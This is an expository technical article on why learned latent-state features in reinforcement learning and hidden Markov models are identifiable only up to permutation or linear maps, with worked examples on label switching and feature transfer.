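# Relabelled latent features: why learned representations are fixed only up to permutation, and why separately trained ones may not combine

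## Latent states, decoders and the reuse of features

A latent state is a hidden condition of the world that determines what an observer sees and what can happen next. In a latent-state model, a small number of these states account for the data. Each state has an index number and its own way of producing observations. The numbering is arbitrary, so two training runs may number the same states differently. This matters when someone builds a single feature out of several runs or tasks and reuses it. The most exact results on this problem come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward.

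Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives two examples of rich data that reflect a simple hidden state. A robot arm's camera produces millions of pixels, but the task depends on perhaps twenty quantities, such as joint angles and gripper position. A patient in intensive care generates laboratory results, vital signs and clinical notes, but treatment may depend on only a handful of regimes, such as "septic" and "recovering". The patient example is closer to what follows, because the regimes form a short list that can be numbered.

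### Decision processes with hidden states

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each of H steps the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, collects a reward r(s,a) and moves to a new state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). This transition probability depends only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value V(s) is the total reward that it earns on average from s to the end of the episode, and Q(s,a) is the same total when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. The two obey a recursion:

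Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), summing over all next states s'.

Anyone who knows P and has a short list of states can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. If every camera image counts as a separate state, the list is too long for this method.

Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) introduced the Block MDP in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*. A Block MDP has a small set of latent states, which the agent can't see, and each latent state produces observations, which it can. From here on, z stands for a latent state and s for an observation. The latent transition distribution T(z'|z,a) gives the probability of moving from z to z' after action a, and the emission distribution o(s|z) gives the probability of observing s in z.

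The model also requires that no observation can come from two different latent states, which makes it tractable. The observations therefore fall into disjoint blocks, one per latent state, and a function ψ, the decoder, maps each observation to the index of its latent state. In a partially observable MDP, the more general model, one image might come from either of two states, and the agent would have to consult its history to tell which. Du and colleagues concede that the block condition looks severe, but defend it as necessary for efficient learning when rewards may depend on the latent state in any way.

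*Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of the combination lock benchmark with three latent states at each step and ten actions. To produce an observation, the environment encodes the latent state and the step number as a string of zeros and ones, adds random noise to every entry and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix that mixes the entries. The agent therefore practically never sees the same vector twice, even though each step has only three latent states.

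Van Vuren, Sloothaak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes*, measure the benefit of hidden structure in terms of regret, the reward an agent loses over T steps of learning compared with the best policy. In some MDPs with n states, no algorithm can keep regret below the order of √(nT). For Block MDPs with n observations, whose latent states are easy enough to reach and to tell apart, their algorithm's regret grows as √T + n, leaving aside logarithms and the numbers of latent states, actions and steps per episode. With a million observations and ten billion steps, and ignoring constants, √(nT) is 100 million and √T + n is about 1.1 million. The n in the second expression comes from having to learn which latent state each observation belongs to.

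That data requirement assumes that the decoder could be any function. Usually the learner searches a restricted class Φ of candidates, such as neural networks of a given shape, and the requirement then no longer depends on the number of possible observations. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics*, gave an algorithm whose data requirement grows with the numbers of latent states, actions and steps and with the logarithm of the size of Φ, even if there are infinitely many possible observations.

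### The low-rank factorisation

A Block MDP is one case of a broader model, the low-rank MDP, in which the transition probabilities factor:

P(s'|s,a) = μ(s')ᵀφ(s,a).

Here φ(s,a) and μ(s') are vectors of d numbers, and the right-hand side is their inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The vector φ(s,a) is the feature. The MDP is called "low-rank" because, if P is written as a table with a row for every pair (s,a) and a column for every s', the factorisation means that the table has rank at most d. The definition in *FLAMBE* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) also limits size: φ(s,a) has length at most 1, and weighting μ(s') by any function of s' with values between 0 and 1, then summing over s', gives a vector no longer than √d. In the related "linear MDP" the learner knows φ from the start, whereas in a low-rank MDP it must find φ. *Provably Efficient Representation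 Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) still draws this distinction in the same terms.

For a Block MDP one can write the two factors down, as Zhang, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs*, do. Give the feature one coordinate for each pair of a latent state and an action. Let φ(s,a) have a 1 in the coordinate for (ψ(s),a) and 0 everywhere else, a pattern known as one-hot. With two latent states and two actions the coordinates are (1,a1), (1,a2), (2,a1), (2,a2), and an observation from state 2 together with action a1 has the feature (0,0,1,0). Now let the (z,a) entry of μ(s') be

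Σ o(s'|z') T(z'|z,a), summing over latent states z'.

This is the probability of seeing s' next after taking action a in latent state z. The inner product with a one-hot vector picks out the entry for (ψ(s),a), which equals P(s'|s,a). The dimension d is the number of latent states times the number of actions, which is 30 for one step of the combination lock.

In the FLAMBE paper, Agarwal and colleagues also describe an alternative to one-hot features, in which φ(s,a) is the probability distribution over the next latent state and μ(s') holds the emission probabilities. This version needs only one coordinate per latent state. They also show that low-rank MDPs are much more general than Block MDPs. For any dimension d of at least 2, there are arbitrarily large low-rank MDPs that can be written as Block MDPs only by giving every observation its own latent state.

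The factorisation is useful because it makes values linear in the feature. When it is substituted into the recursion for Q, the sum over next observations becomes φ(s,a)ᵀθ, where θ = Σ μ(s')V(s') does not depend on s or a. So Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + φ(s,a)ᵀθ. For any policy, a learner with the right feature and a known reward therefore has d numbers to estimate at each step. In the one-hot case, each number is the average value of the next observation after one latent state and one action.

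### Learning the feature from transitions

If someone supplied the latent state alongside each observation, learning the decoder would be ordinary supervised learning. But the agent has only a record of its observations, its actions and the observations that followed. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that learning without latent-state information is strictly harder than the corresponding supervised task.

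Maximum likelihood turns that record into a feature. The learner collects triples (s,a,s'), considers candidate functions φ from a class Φ and μ from a class Υ, and picks the pair that makes the observed transitions most probable, which is to say the pair that maximises

Σ log( φ(s,a)ᵀμ(s') ), summing over all the triples.

The usual assumption, realizability, is that the true φ and μ are among the candidates. With enough data, the learned product φ(s,a)ᵀμ(s') then comes close to the true transition probability on the kind of data the learner collected. This guarantee applies to the product and does not determine the order of the features in φ.

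Other training objectives avoid modelling the emissions, which can be complicated when observations are images. Zhang and colleagues search for functions of the next observation that the current feature cannot predict linearly, then change the feature until it can. Mhammedi and colleagues train a network to predict the agent's action from the present observation and a later one. Both methods infer latent states from how observations follow one another, without access to the states' indices.

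### Reusing a frozen feature

Learning a decoder takes a lot of work, and related tasks often share one. In the 2022 transfer paper, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an agent that navigates several buildings with the same floor plan. The latent states are positions on the map, and the latent transitions are the same in every building. Wall colours and lighting differ, so each building has its own emission distribution. An agent that has learned to read its position from images in one building should not have to relearn this skill in the next.

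They formalise the idea in two phases. In the first, pre-training, the agent interacts with K source tasks, where task k has transitions P_k(s'|s,a) = μ_k(s')ᵀφ(s,a). All the tasks share the feature φ, and each has its own μ_k. The learner fits φ and the K μ's jointly by maximising the sum of the tasks' log-likelihoods. Sharing φ improves the error bound, because the complexity of Φ enters once for all the tasks and only the complexity of Υ is multiplied by K.

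In the second phase the agent moves to a target task and loses access to the sources. It keeps the feature fixed and trains only a linear rule on top. Working backwards from the last step, it fits weights w by least squares, with a small penalty on large weights, so that wᵀφ(s,a) predicts the value of the next observation. It then scores each action by r(s,a) + wᵀφ(s,a), plus a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. For one-hot features, the weight for (z,a) is the mean next-step value over all visits to that pair, shrunk slightly towards zero, and the bonus falls as the number of those visits rises. Apart from the reward, the agent uses only the code for each observation.

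This works only if the target resembles the sources. Agarwal and colleagues require that, for every next observation s', the target's μ(s') be a weighted sum of the sources' μ_k(s'), with weights that may vary with s'. Roughly, any observation that can follow a given observation and action in the target must also be able to follow them in at least one source. Later work, including *The Limits of Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Latent Low-rank Structure* (2024), keeps the two-phase arrangement.

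### Permutations and their matrices

A permutation of the numbers 1 to n is a rule that sends each number to one of the same n numbers and never sends two to the same place. Take n = 3 and let π send 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Its matrix P_π has a single 1 in each row and each column:

```
        0  0  1
P_π  =  1  0  0
        0  1  0
```

Multiplying the column vector (a, b, c) by this matrix gives (c, a, b), so each entry moves down one position and the last moves to the top. For example, P_π turns the one-hot vector for 1 into the one-hot vector for 2. The transpose of the matrix (rows and columns exchanged) undoes the move, so P_πᵀP_π is the identity matrix. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 permutations of three things and n! of n things, so ten latent states have 3,628,800 permutations.

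A relabelling is a permutation π of the latent indices. When a feature has a coordinate for each pair (z,a) of latent state and action, the relabelling moves the coordinate (z,a) to (π(z),a), so only the state's index changes.

### Two states in red and blue

A proof by Agarwal and colleagues in the transfer paper gives the smallest useful example. The world has two latent states, z1 and z2, and never moves between them, whatever the agent does. Suppose each episode starts in either state with equal probability. In task 1, z1 produces red observations from a set R1, and z2 produces red observations from a separate set R2. In task 2 the observations are all blue, from B1 for z1 and B2 for z2, so the two tasks share no observations.

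| Latent state | Seen in task 1 | Seen in task 2 | Index under the true decoder | One-hot code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | R1 | B1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| z2 | R2 | B2 | 2 | (0, 1) |

The codes have two coordinates because actions change nothing here and can drop out of the notation.

Maximum likelihood can find the red blocks from task 1 alone. Suppose R1 consists of images r1 and r2, R2 consists of r3 and r4, and each state shows its two images equally often. After r1 the agent sees r1 or r2, each with probability 1/2, and a model with the right blocks predicts these probabilities. A decoder that groups r1 with r3 and r2 with r4 gives r1 and r3 the same code, so the model must make the same prediction after both. Its best prediction is 1/4 for each of the four images, so every transition in the data gets probability 1/4 instead of 1/2. This lowers the log-likelihood by log 2, about 0.69, per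 transition, and after a few dozen transitions there is little doubt which grouping is right. The same reasoning separates B1 from B2 in task 2.

The target task has the same two latent states and shows both colours. The agent sees observations from R1 and B1 equally often in z1, and from R2 and B2 equally often in z2. The target's μ is therefore half of task 1's plus half of task 2's, which satisfies the weighted-sum requirement. A linear learner with the true decoder as its frozen feature has two weights to fit, one for z1 and one for z2, however many red and blue images there are.

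## Why a correct feature can be relabelled

Maximum likelihood sorted the red images into R1 and R2, but the data do not determine which group is numbered 1. A decoder that maps R1 to 2 and R2 to 1 predicts every transition in task 1 as well as one that maps R1 to 1 and R2 to 2. Both decoders group the images in the same way and differ only in how the groups are numbered. Statisticians have long studied this ambiguity in models simpler than a Block MDP. No amount of data removes it, and under fairly mild conditions it is the only ambiguity left.

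### Identifiability up to a set of transformations

Each setting θ of a statistical model's parameters gives a probability distribution over what an observer can see. The model is identifiable if different settings always give different distributions. This definition assumes the observer knows the distribution exactly, as if from unlimited data, so it concerns what a learner could determine in principle, not how much data the learner would need.

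Models with discrete hidden states fail this test. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) point out in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that renumbering the r hidden classes doesn't change the distribution of the observations, so the map from parameters to distributions is at least r!-to-one.

The usual remedy is to weaken the definition of identification. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*, give a general version for maps from observations to latent variables. Let 𝒜 be a set of invertible transformations. A learner identifies the true map up to 𝒜 if its learned map equals the true map followed by some member of 𝒜. The smaller 𝒜 is, the more precisely the data determine the map. If 𝒜 contains only the transformation that changes nothing, the learner recovers the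 latent variables exactly.

When 𝒜 is the set of permutations, the model is identifiable up to relabelling. A learned decoder then assigns each observation s the index π(ψ(s)), with the same permutation π for all observations. A learner that used one permutation for some images of a state and another for the rest would not meet the definition.

### The permutation proof

Write Π for any permutation matrix, so that ΠᵀΠ is the identity. Take the true factors φ and μ of a low-rank MDP and apply Π to both:

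(Πμ(s'))ᵀ(Πφ(s,a)) = μ(s')ᵀ ΠᵀΠ φ(s,a)
= μ(s')ᵀφ(s,a).

The relabelled pair gives every transition the same probability as the original pair, so it has the same log-likelihood on every data set. Neither more data nor a better optimiser would separate the two. A training run may end up with either, depending on accidents such as the network's random initialisation.

A learner could avoid this ambiguity only if its candidate class contained φ but not Πφ, which is rare in practice. In a neural network with one output per latent state, swapping two rows of the last layer's weights (and the two matching offsets) swaps the two outputs, so the class contains every relabelling of every feature in it. The proof uses only one property of Π, that ΠᵀΠ is the identity. Rotations also have this property, but they are a separate ambiguity.

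With n latent states there are n! equally good labellings. If each time step has its own feature, as in the definition Agarwal and colleagues use in their transfer paper, the proof applies to each of the H steps separately, which gives (n!)^H labellings. The combination lock has three latent states per step, so it allows 6 labellings at one step and 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, over ten steps.

If the same rules govern every time step, the same permutation must apply at every step, so there are again n! possible relabellings. *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) proves this for systems in which a discrete hidden state selects the current law of motion from a fixed set.

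The algebra also holds for reorderings of the coordinates that don't come from renaming states. The combination lock has 30 coordinates at each step, and all 30! orders of them give the same predictions, but only 3! = 6 of those orders come from renaming states. A feature built by first decoding the observation into a state and then attaching the action can vary only in those six ways.

### A hidden Markov example

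A hidden Markov model is a latent-state model without actions. Unlike in a Block MDP, two states may emit the same observation.

A chain has two states, and each state emits either "a" or "b". The chain starts in state 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise in state 2. It moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.1 and from state 2 to state 1 with probability 0.2, and otherwise stays where it is. State 1 emits "a" with probability 0.7, and state 2 emits it with probability 0.1.

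Four hidden paths can produce the sequence "a, b":

| Hidden path | Start × emit "a" × move × emit "b" | Probability | Same path after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2/3 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.3 | 0.126 | 2, 2 |
| 1, 2 | 2/3 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.042 | 2, 1 |
| 2, 1 | 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.002 | 1, 2 |
| 2, 2 | 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.024 | 1, 1 |

The total is 0.194. If we exchange the names of the two states, the start becomes (1/3, 2/3), the transition table becomes [[0.8, 0.2], [0.1, 0.9]], and state 1 emits "a" with probability 0.1 and state 2 with probability 0.7. The four products are the same numbers in a different order, so the total is still 0.194. Relabelling leaves the total unchanged for a sequence of any length, because it only reorders the sum over hidden paths.

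Zubia and Jansen (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, write the general rule in matrices. If p is the starting distribution, T the transition matrix and B the matrix with one row of emission probabilities per state, the relabelled model has

p' = Πp, T' = ΠTΠᵀ, B' = ΠB.

The start probabilities, transition probabilities and emission rows must all be relabelled together. Swapping only the emission rows in the example lowers the probability of "a, b" to 0.154, and comparing the model with data would soon reveal the mistake.

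It can be hard to tell whether two models are relabellings of each other. Zubia and Jansen prove that this is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for graph isomorphism. The difficulty comes from states that share emission probabilities. When every state has different emission probabilities, one can match the states by comparing the rows of B.

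### What three observations determine

Renumbering is always possible, but a model might leave more than that open. Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, proved that a hidden Markov model leaves nothing else open under these conditions:

- The number n of hidden states is known.
- The chain is stationary, meaning that its starting distribution stays the same after a transition.
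- The transition matrix has full rank, so no row is a weighted sum of the others.
- The emission distributions are linearly independent, so none is a weighted sum of the others.

The joint distribution of three consecutive observations then fixes the transition matrix and every emission distribution, up to relabelling. The theorem does not otherwise restrict the shape of the emissions. The two-state example meets the conditions because one state's probability stays at 2/3 after a transition (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 2/3), and neither the transition rows nor the emission rows are multiples of each other. A Block MDP always meets the emission condition, because distributions on separate blocks are linearly independent.

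Two observations would not be enough for the example, which has four free parameters, two for transitions and two for emissions. In a stationary sequence of two symbols, the distribution of a pair has only two free numbers, for instance the probability of "a" (here 0.5) and of "a, b" (0.194). A quite different model matches both: it starts in either state with probability 1/2, stays in the same state at each step with probability 0.675, and emits "a" with probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2. A third observation distinguishes the two models, because "a, a, a" has probability 0.1928 in the original and 0.1908 in the other. The gap is small, so a learner would need a good deal of data to notice it.

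The proof looks at the chain from its middle. Once the second hidden state is given, the three observations are independent of one another. Their joint distribution is therefore a sum with one term per value i of that state:

P(y₁,y₂,y₃) = Σ F_i(y₁) B_i(y₂) G_i(y₃), summing over i.

Here F_i(y₁) is the probability that the first observation is y₁ and the second state is i, B_i is the emission distribution of state i, and G_i is the distribution of the observation that follows state i.

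A theorem of Joseph Kruskal, which Allman and colleagues had already applied to hidden Markov models, gives a condition under which a three-way table can be split into such terms in only one way. The Kruskal rank of a list of vectors is the largest m for which every m of them are linearly independent. If the Kruskal ranks of the three lists F, B and G add up to at least 2n + 2, the split is unique except for the order of the terms and for constants that move between factors. Under the conditions of Gassiat and colleagues, each list has Kruskal rank n, so the ranks add up to 3n, which is at least 2n + 2 whenever n is 2 or more. The constants are fixed because probabilities must sum to 1, so only the order of the terms, which is the labelling, remains undetermined.

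The transition matrix then follows from G. In the example, the observation after state 1 is "a" with probability 0.64. If the chain stays in state 1 with probability x, then 0.7x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.64, so x = 0.9.

Weaker conditions require longer sequences. In *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models*, Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister (2014) require the emission distributions only to differ from one another. They also require the chain to be ergodic, so that it keeps returning to every state and does not cycle. For a stationary chain with n states, their theorem needs 2n + 1 consecutive observations. Without stationarity, it needs (2n + 1)(n² − 2n + 2) + 1, which is 1,723 for ten states. They also show that the data determine the number of states among models that meet these conditions.

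The assumption that the transition matrix has full rank is harder to drop. If both rows of a two-state transition matrix are equal, successive observations are independent draws from a single mixture of the two emission distributions, and many pairs of emission distributions produce the same mixture.

For finite alphabets, one can instead allow identifiability to fail for some parameter settings. Allman and colleagues call a model generically identifiable if these settings form a set of measure zero, which a random choice of parameters would hit with probability zero. Petrie proved in 1969 that discrete hidden Markov models are generically identifiable up to relabelling, given the distribution of the whole sequence. Allman and colleagues' 2009 proof needs only the distribution of a short stretch of the sequence. For ten hidden states, it needs 19 consecutive observations if the states emit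 two symbols and three if they emit ten.

Vinayagasothy, Haddis and colleagues (2026) build on the three-observation theorem in *The Hidden Markov Ising Model with Exogenous Covariates*, which models weekly gun deaths in 3,109 US counties. Each county is coded +1 in a week with at least one death and −1 otherwise, and a hidden national state sets both the counties' individual tendencies and the strength of the links between neighbours. To use the theorem, they proved that different weights always give different emission distributions, and that these distributions are linearly independent except on a set of measure zero. Given these two results, three consecutive weeks identify all the parameters up to relabelling if the chain is stationary and its transition matrix has full rank. They call the stationarity assumption unrealistic in practice and also give versions without it, which need the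 longer sequences of Alexandrovich and colleagues.

Some models have a second ambiguity besides the labelling. In *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026), each hidden state emits whole curves, and the same three-way split identifies the states up to a common permutation. The vectors that describe how a state's curves vary are still identified only up to sign or, in special cases, up to rotation.

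All these theorems assume that the distribution is known exactly. With finite data, a model that is identifiable up to relabelling can still be impractical to recover, and the difficulty depends on how similar the states look. Pham, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models*, study states that emit Gaussian noise around a centre. Suppose there are four centres, with a smallest distance Δ between any two. If the centres form two well-separated pairs, the bound on the error in locating them grows as Δ⁻² when Δ shrinks. If all four lie in one cluster, it grows as Δ⁻⁶. Halving Δ therefore multiplies the bound by 4 in the first case and by 64 in the second. Because the error falls with the square root of the sample size, restoring the old bound takes about 16 times as much data in the first case and about 4,096 times as much in the second.

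### Label switching in mixture models

Allman and colleagues consider identifiability up to relabelling good enough for most practical work with maximum likelihood, which returns a single fitted model. But they warn of major problems in Bayesian statistics, where an analyst works with many fitted models at once.

The standard case is the mixture model, in which each observation comes independently from one of n components. Component k has a weight η_k, the share of observations it produces, and parameters θ_k such as a mean and a variance. A Bayesian analyst combines a prior distribution over all these parameters with the data to get a posterior distribution, and usually draws thousands of samples from it with a Markov chain Monte Carlo program. The prior normally treats the components alike, and *Folded Transport MCMC* (2026) notes that every permutation of a sample's components then has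 the same posterior density as the sample itself. The posterior therefore has n! symmetric peaks, and a sampler may move from one to another as it runs, which statisticians call label switching.

Suppose 70% of the data lie near 0 and 30% lie near 10. In half the samples, component 1 has mean 0 and weight 0.7, and in the other half, mean 10 and weight 0.3. Averaged over the samples, its mean is 5, where there are no data, and its weight is 0.5. Component 2 has the same averages. The documentation of Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian modelling, warns that with two components the average weight is always 1/2, whatever the data are. *Dealing with label switching in mixture models* (Stephens, 2000) says that such averages often lead to "nonsensical answers". A later review, *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem* (Jasra, Holmes and Stephens), calls them useless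 for inference.

The more fully a sampler explores the posterior, the less its averages distinguish the components. Malsiner-Walli, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Grün (2026) observe in *CliPS* that if a chain has converged and visited all the peaks equally, its estimates should be identical for every component. A chain that stays near one peak gives sensible-looking averages only because it has missed the rest of the posterior. Label switching also distorts the usual check on convergence, which compares averages across chains.

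A common response is to order the components, for example by always giving the number 1 to the one with the smallest mean. *A Bayesian Framework for Latent Compliance Modeling in Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) describes an analysis with two hidden groups that sorted every sample by one coordinate of the group means, which worked because that coordinate separated the groups. Malsiner-Walli and colleagues point out that such a rule fails when some components share a mean and differ only in variance, and that a valid rule is hard to find when each component has many parameters.

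### What a relabelling leaves unchanged

Averaging fails for quantities that belong to a numbered component. Many others do not depend on the numbers, and *A fast non-reversible sampler for Bayesian mixture models* (2025) accordingly treats label switching as a possible non-issue when an analyst wants only those. The hidden Markov example contains both kinds:

| Quantity | Original labelling | Relabelled |
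|---|---|---|
| Probability of starting in state 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Probability that state 1 emits "a" | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Probability that the second state is 1, given "a, b" | 0.660 | 0.340 |
| Probability of the sequence "a, b" | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Long-run share of "a" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that both observations came from the same state, given "a, b" | 0.773 | 0.773 |

Relabelling the hidden states does not change the likelihood of any data set or any prediction about future observations. It also does not change quantities averaged over the hidden states, such as the overall effect of a treatment in a trial with hidden groups of patients. The partition of the observations stays the same because it depends only on which observations belong together. The collection of emission distributions also stays the same if their order is ignored.

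### The objection that names do not matter

Because so much survives relabelling, the ambiguity could be called trivial, and Ahuja and colleagues come close to doing so. They describe identification up to permutations as the "gold standard" and remark that the indices of the latent variables are unimportant for many downstream tasks.

Relabelling a single feature does not change what a linear learner can predict from it. Suppose the learner fits weights w on top of φ. If a permutation matrix Π relabels the feature as Πφ, the learner can use weights Πw and get the same output, because (Πw)ᵀ(Πφ) = wᵀφ. The vectors Πw and w have the same length, so a penalty on large weights does not favour either labelling. An agent that receives a relabelled decoder as its frozen feature will therefore make the same predictions from the same data.

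The argument depends on Π being the same everywhere. Each theorem above shows that one fitted model matches the process that produced its data up to some permutation. A second run has its own permutation, which the theorems do not relate to the first. In the example with red and blue images, a run on task 1 may give R1 the number 1 while a run on task 2 gives B1 the number 2, although R1 and B1 come from the same latent state. Both decoders are correct up to relabelling. If each run's labelling were uniformly random, two runs would agree half the time with two latent states and almost never with ten.

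## How relabelling differs from rotation, merged states and missing data

A learned feature can differ from the true one by a permutation. It can also hold the right information in mixed coordinates, give two latent states the same code, or be wrong on inputs that never appeared in training. Each of these four problems can occur even when the model fits the source data perfectly, and each needs a different repair.

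### Change of basis

In a general low-rank MDP, the permutation is a special case of a much larger ambiguity. The permutation proof also works for any invertible d × d matrix A if φ becomes Aφ and μ becomes A⁻ᵀμ, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The inner product then contains A⁻¹A, which is the identity, so every transition keeps its probability. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Neither coordinate now marks a single state, but the feature has lost no information. As with a permutation, a linear learner can compensate by changing its weights from w to A⁻ᵀw. The definition of a low-rank MDP limits the size of φ and μ, which rules out some matrices but no rotations, because rotations leave lengths unchanged.

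If d is the true rank of the transition table, a change of basis is also the only ambiguity. Suppose the pairs (φ, μ) and (φ', μ') agree on the probability of every transition. Then there are d next observations whose μ vectors are linearly independent, and their μ' vectors are independent too. Let M and M' be the matrices with these vectors as columns. Because the predictions are equal, M'ᵀφ' = Mᵀφ for every observation and action, so φ' = Aφ with A = M'⁻ᵀMᵀ.

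Requiring one-hot codes restricts this infinite family to permutations. Suppose φ uses all d one-hot codes and Aφ must also be one-hot. Multiplying A by the i-th one-hot vector gives the i-th column of A, so every column of A must be one-hot. No two columns can be equal, because A is invertible. The columns of A are therefore the d one-hot vectors in some order, which makes A a permutation matrix.

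### Linear identifiability

The same algebra covers many neural networks that choose an answer from a list. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, study models that turn an input x into a vector f(x) of M numbers and give each possible answer y a vector g(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)). Image classifiers and language models such as GPT-3 both have this form. In a language model, x is the preceding text and y is the next token.

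Suppose two training runs, f, g and f', g', give exactly the same probabilities. Dividing the probability of an answer y by that of a reference answer y₀ cancels the normalising constant, and taking logarithms gives

(g(y) − g(y₀))ᵀf(x) = (g'(y) − g'(y₀))ᵀf'(x).

Taking M answers gives M such equations. If the difference vectors are linearly independent in both runs, solving the equations gives f'(x) = Af(x), with the same A for every x. In one dimension, for example, if the difference is 2 in the first run and −1 in the second, then f'(x) = −2f(x) for every x.

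Roeder and colleagues call the requirement of M independent differences the diversity condition. Meeting it requires at least M + 1 possible answers. GPT-2 meets it easily, with about 50,000 tokens and vectors of at most a few thousand entries, but a classifier with ten classes and a 512-number feature does not.

The theorem also needs the two runs to give exactly equal probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal ones are not enough. In a two-dimensional version of their construction, the class vectors g(y) sit around a circle, and the input vectors for each class point roughly towards its class vector. A second model puts the classes around the circle in a different order and moves their input vectors with them. As the class vectors grow longer and the input vectors stay fixed,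 both models give the correct class a probability close to 1, so the difference between their predictions shrinks towards zero. No linear map takes one arrangement to the other, because an invertible linear map of the plane either keeps the order of directions around the circle or reverses it.

More recent theorems deal with joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA learns to predict the embedding (a vector) of one observation, such as the next frame of a video, from the embedding of a related one, without reconstructing pixels. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that if the prediction error is zero, it stays zero under any invertible linear map of the embeddings, provided the predictor is changed to match.

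A 2026 theorem narrows this to rotations and reflections for LeJEPA, a variant whose training also pushes the embeddings towards a standard Gaussian distribution. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, assume the following:

- The latent variables are independent standard Gaussians, and the embedding has one entry for each of them.
- The related observation comes from latent variables z' = ρz + √(1−ρ²)η, where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1.
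- The embeddings have exactly a standard Gaussian distribution.
- Training reaches the smallest possible average squared distance between the embeddings of related observations.

Under these conditions the embedding equals Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. The proof splits each entry of the embedding into a part that is linear in z, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The correlation between related observations is ρ for the linear part, ρ² for the quadratic part and ρ³ for the cubic part, or 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 when ρ = 0.9. Because the total variance is fixed, any nonlinear part lowers the correlation and so increases the distance between related embeddings.

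Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent latent variables, a stationary distribution and additive noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee linear recovery. They trained an encoder on images of a simulated two-joint robot arm. A linear map from the joint angles explained 95% of the variance in the embeddings when the angles were drawn from the Gaussian process above, with ρ at 0.9 or more. The linear map never explained more than 50% when the angles came from the trajectories of a trained policy. Those trajectories broke several of the assumptions, so the test does not isolate the effect of non-Gaussian latents.

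The converse also depends on the latent variables filling ordinary flat space. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar recovery theorem for latent variables spread uniformly over a sphere, such as viewing directions. In this theorem, Q must also map the latent space onto itself. For example, the angles of a two-joint arm form a torus, the product of two circles. If the circles have equal radius, Q can only turn or reflect each circle and swap the two. This rules out every rotation that mixes the joints, but the joints' labels are still arbitrary.

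### Permutation with rescaling

Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as separate voices from several microphones. It cannot recover their order or their scale, because a voice twice as loud makes the same recording if every microphone is half as sensitive to it. The usual guarantee is therefore

ẑ = ΠΛz + c,

where ẑ is the learned vector, Λ is a diagonal matrix of non-zero scale factors and c is a constant offset. A relabelling is the case with Λ equal to the identity and no offset. One-hot codes have no freedom of scale, since their entries can only be 0 or 1.

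ICA can detect a rotation because rotating independent sources usually makes them dependent. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the coordinates are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Exactly one of them is always zero, so they are dependent. Standard Gaussian sources stay independent under rotation because their joint density depends only on the length of z. This is why the theorem of Klindt and colleagues cannot identify the latent features more precisely than up to a rotation.

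Ahuja and colleagues combine the two steps in their paper on supervised learning. They consider a learner that predicts as many labels as there are latent variables, where each label is a weighted sum of those variables plus noise. Fitting the labels determines the representation up to an invertible linear map. If the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian, requiring independent coordinates then leaves only permutation and scaling undetermined.

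Observing small changes to the latent variables can replace assumptions about their distribution. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022) compares images from before and after an agent moves one ball along one axis. The images are not labelled with which variable changed or by how much. If the perturbations together cover every direction, the learned vector is Az + c for some invertible matrix A. A change of size b in variable j then moves the learned vector by b times the j-th column of A. Training also requires each such change to affect only one learned coordinate, so every column of A has exactly one non-zero entry. As in the one-hot argument, this fixes the variables up to permutation, but the non-zero entries can have any size, so A is a permutation matrix times a diagonal matrix.

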